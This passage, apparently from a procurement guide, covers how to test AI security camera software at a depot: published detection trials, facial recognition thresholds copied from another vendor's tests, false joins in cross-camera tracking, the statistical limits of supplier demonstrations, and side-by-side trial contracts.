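Few sites publish tests like the depot's. Transport for London staged incidents but reported no detection rate, and the French operators did not run the staged tests that their evaluation committee wanted. NPSA keeps its grades confidential. Other buyers would learn a good deal if sites published the number of crossings, the conditions and the overall results. A site could do this without saying where the misses occurred, since a report on camera 14 would help a thief.

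A security team can also rely on test results from the wrong product. Essex Police said it would set its live facial recognition to a threshold of "0.6 or above" so that false matches would be equally rare across demographic groups. Campaigners pointed out that this figure came from tests of another company's algorithm, as reported in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory has since published an evaluation of the software the force uses. Confidence scores have no common scale, so 0.6 on one system may correspond to 0.4 or 0.8 on another. A depot that copied its thresholds from a neighbour with different software would make the same mistake.

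Systems that follow people between cameras have a similar testing gap. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took*, from November 2026, describes hypothetical software that joins two genuine clips of different people into one false route through a hospital. Common benchmarks test tracking within one camera or face matching, so a high score does not show that routes across cameras are reliable. The article calls for end-to-end trials that count wrong joins and broken tracks separately. Separate counts matter because security staff lose a suspect when a track breaks but may accuse a bystander when clips are wrongly joined.

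### Buying after a demonstration

Trade advice in 2026 has moved towards this kind of testing. Carnevale (2026), in *AI in Security*, urges buyers to "buy capability, not theater" and emphasises practical testing, governance and human oversight. Computer Weekly's *Stop buying AI, start buying outcomes*, written about cybersecurity tools, advises buyers to start with the work rather than the model by asking staff where they are overloaded. Asking this at the depot would have identified the operator who has to leave the screen to open the gate.

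A supplier's demonstration provides narrower evidence, because the supplier chooses the scene, the weather, the settings and usually the intruder, and it lasts only an hour. Ten detections out of ten support a detection rate of only 74% or more, even for the conditions shown. An hour without a false alarm is weaker evidence still, because a system that averages 20 false alarms in a 12-hour night, more than three times the depot's limit, would have none in a typical hour about 19% of the time.

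Demonstrations are still useful for rejecting products. If the software can't detect a person walking across a well-lit yard while its own engineers are adjusting it, the team can reject it without further testing. A demonstration also shows how an alert looks on the screen and whether the operator can replay it quickly.

The depot's team invites the two best suppliers to connect their software to the same cameras for the 28-night count, with the alerts going to a log instead of the operator. This exposes both products to the same foxes and rain, and later to the same crossings. The contract makes the final payment depend on the acceptance rules and gives the depot access to the confidence scores and logs it needs to investigate a miss. A supplier may reasonably object that a failed lamp is not its fault, so the contract should establish before the crossings begin who is responsible for lighting,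 camera positions and the network.
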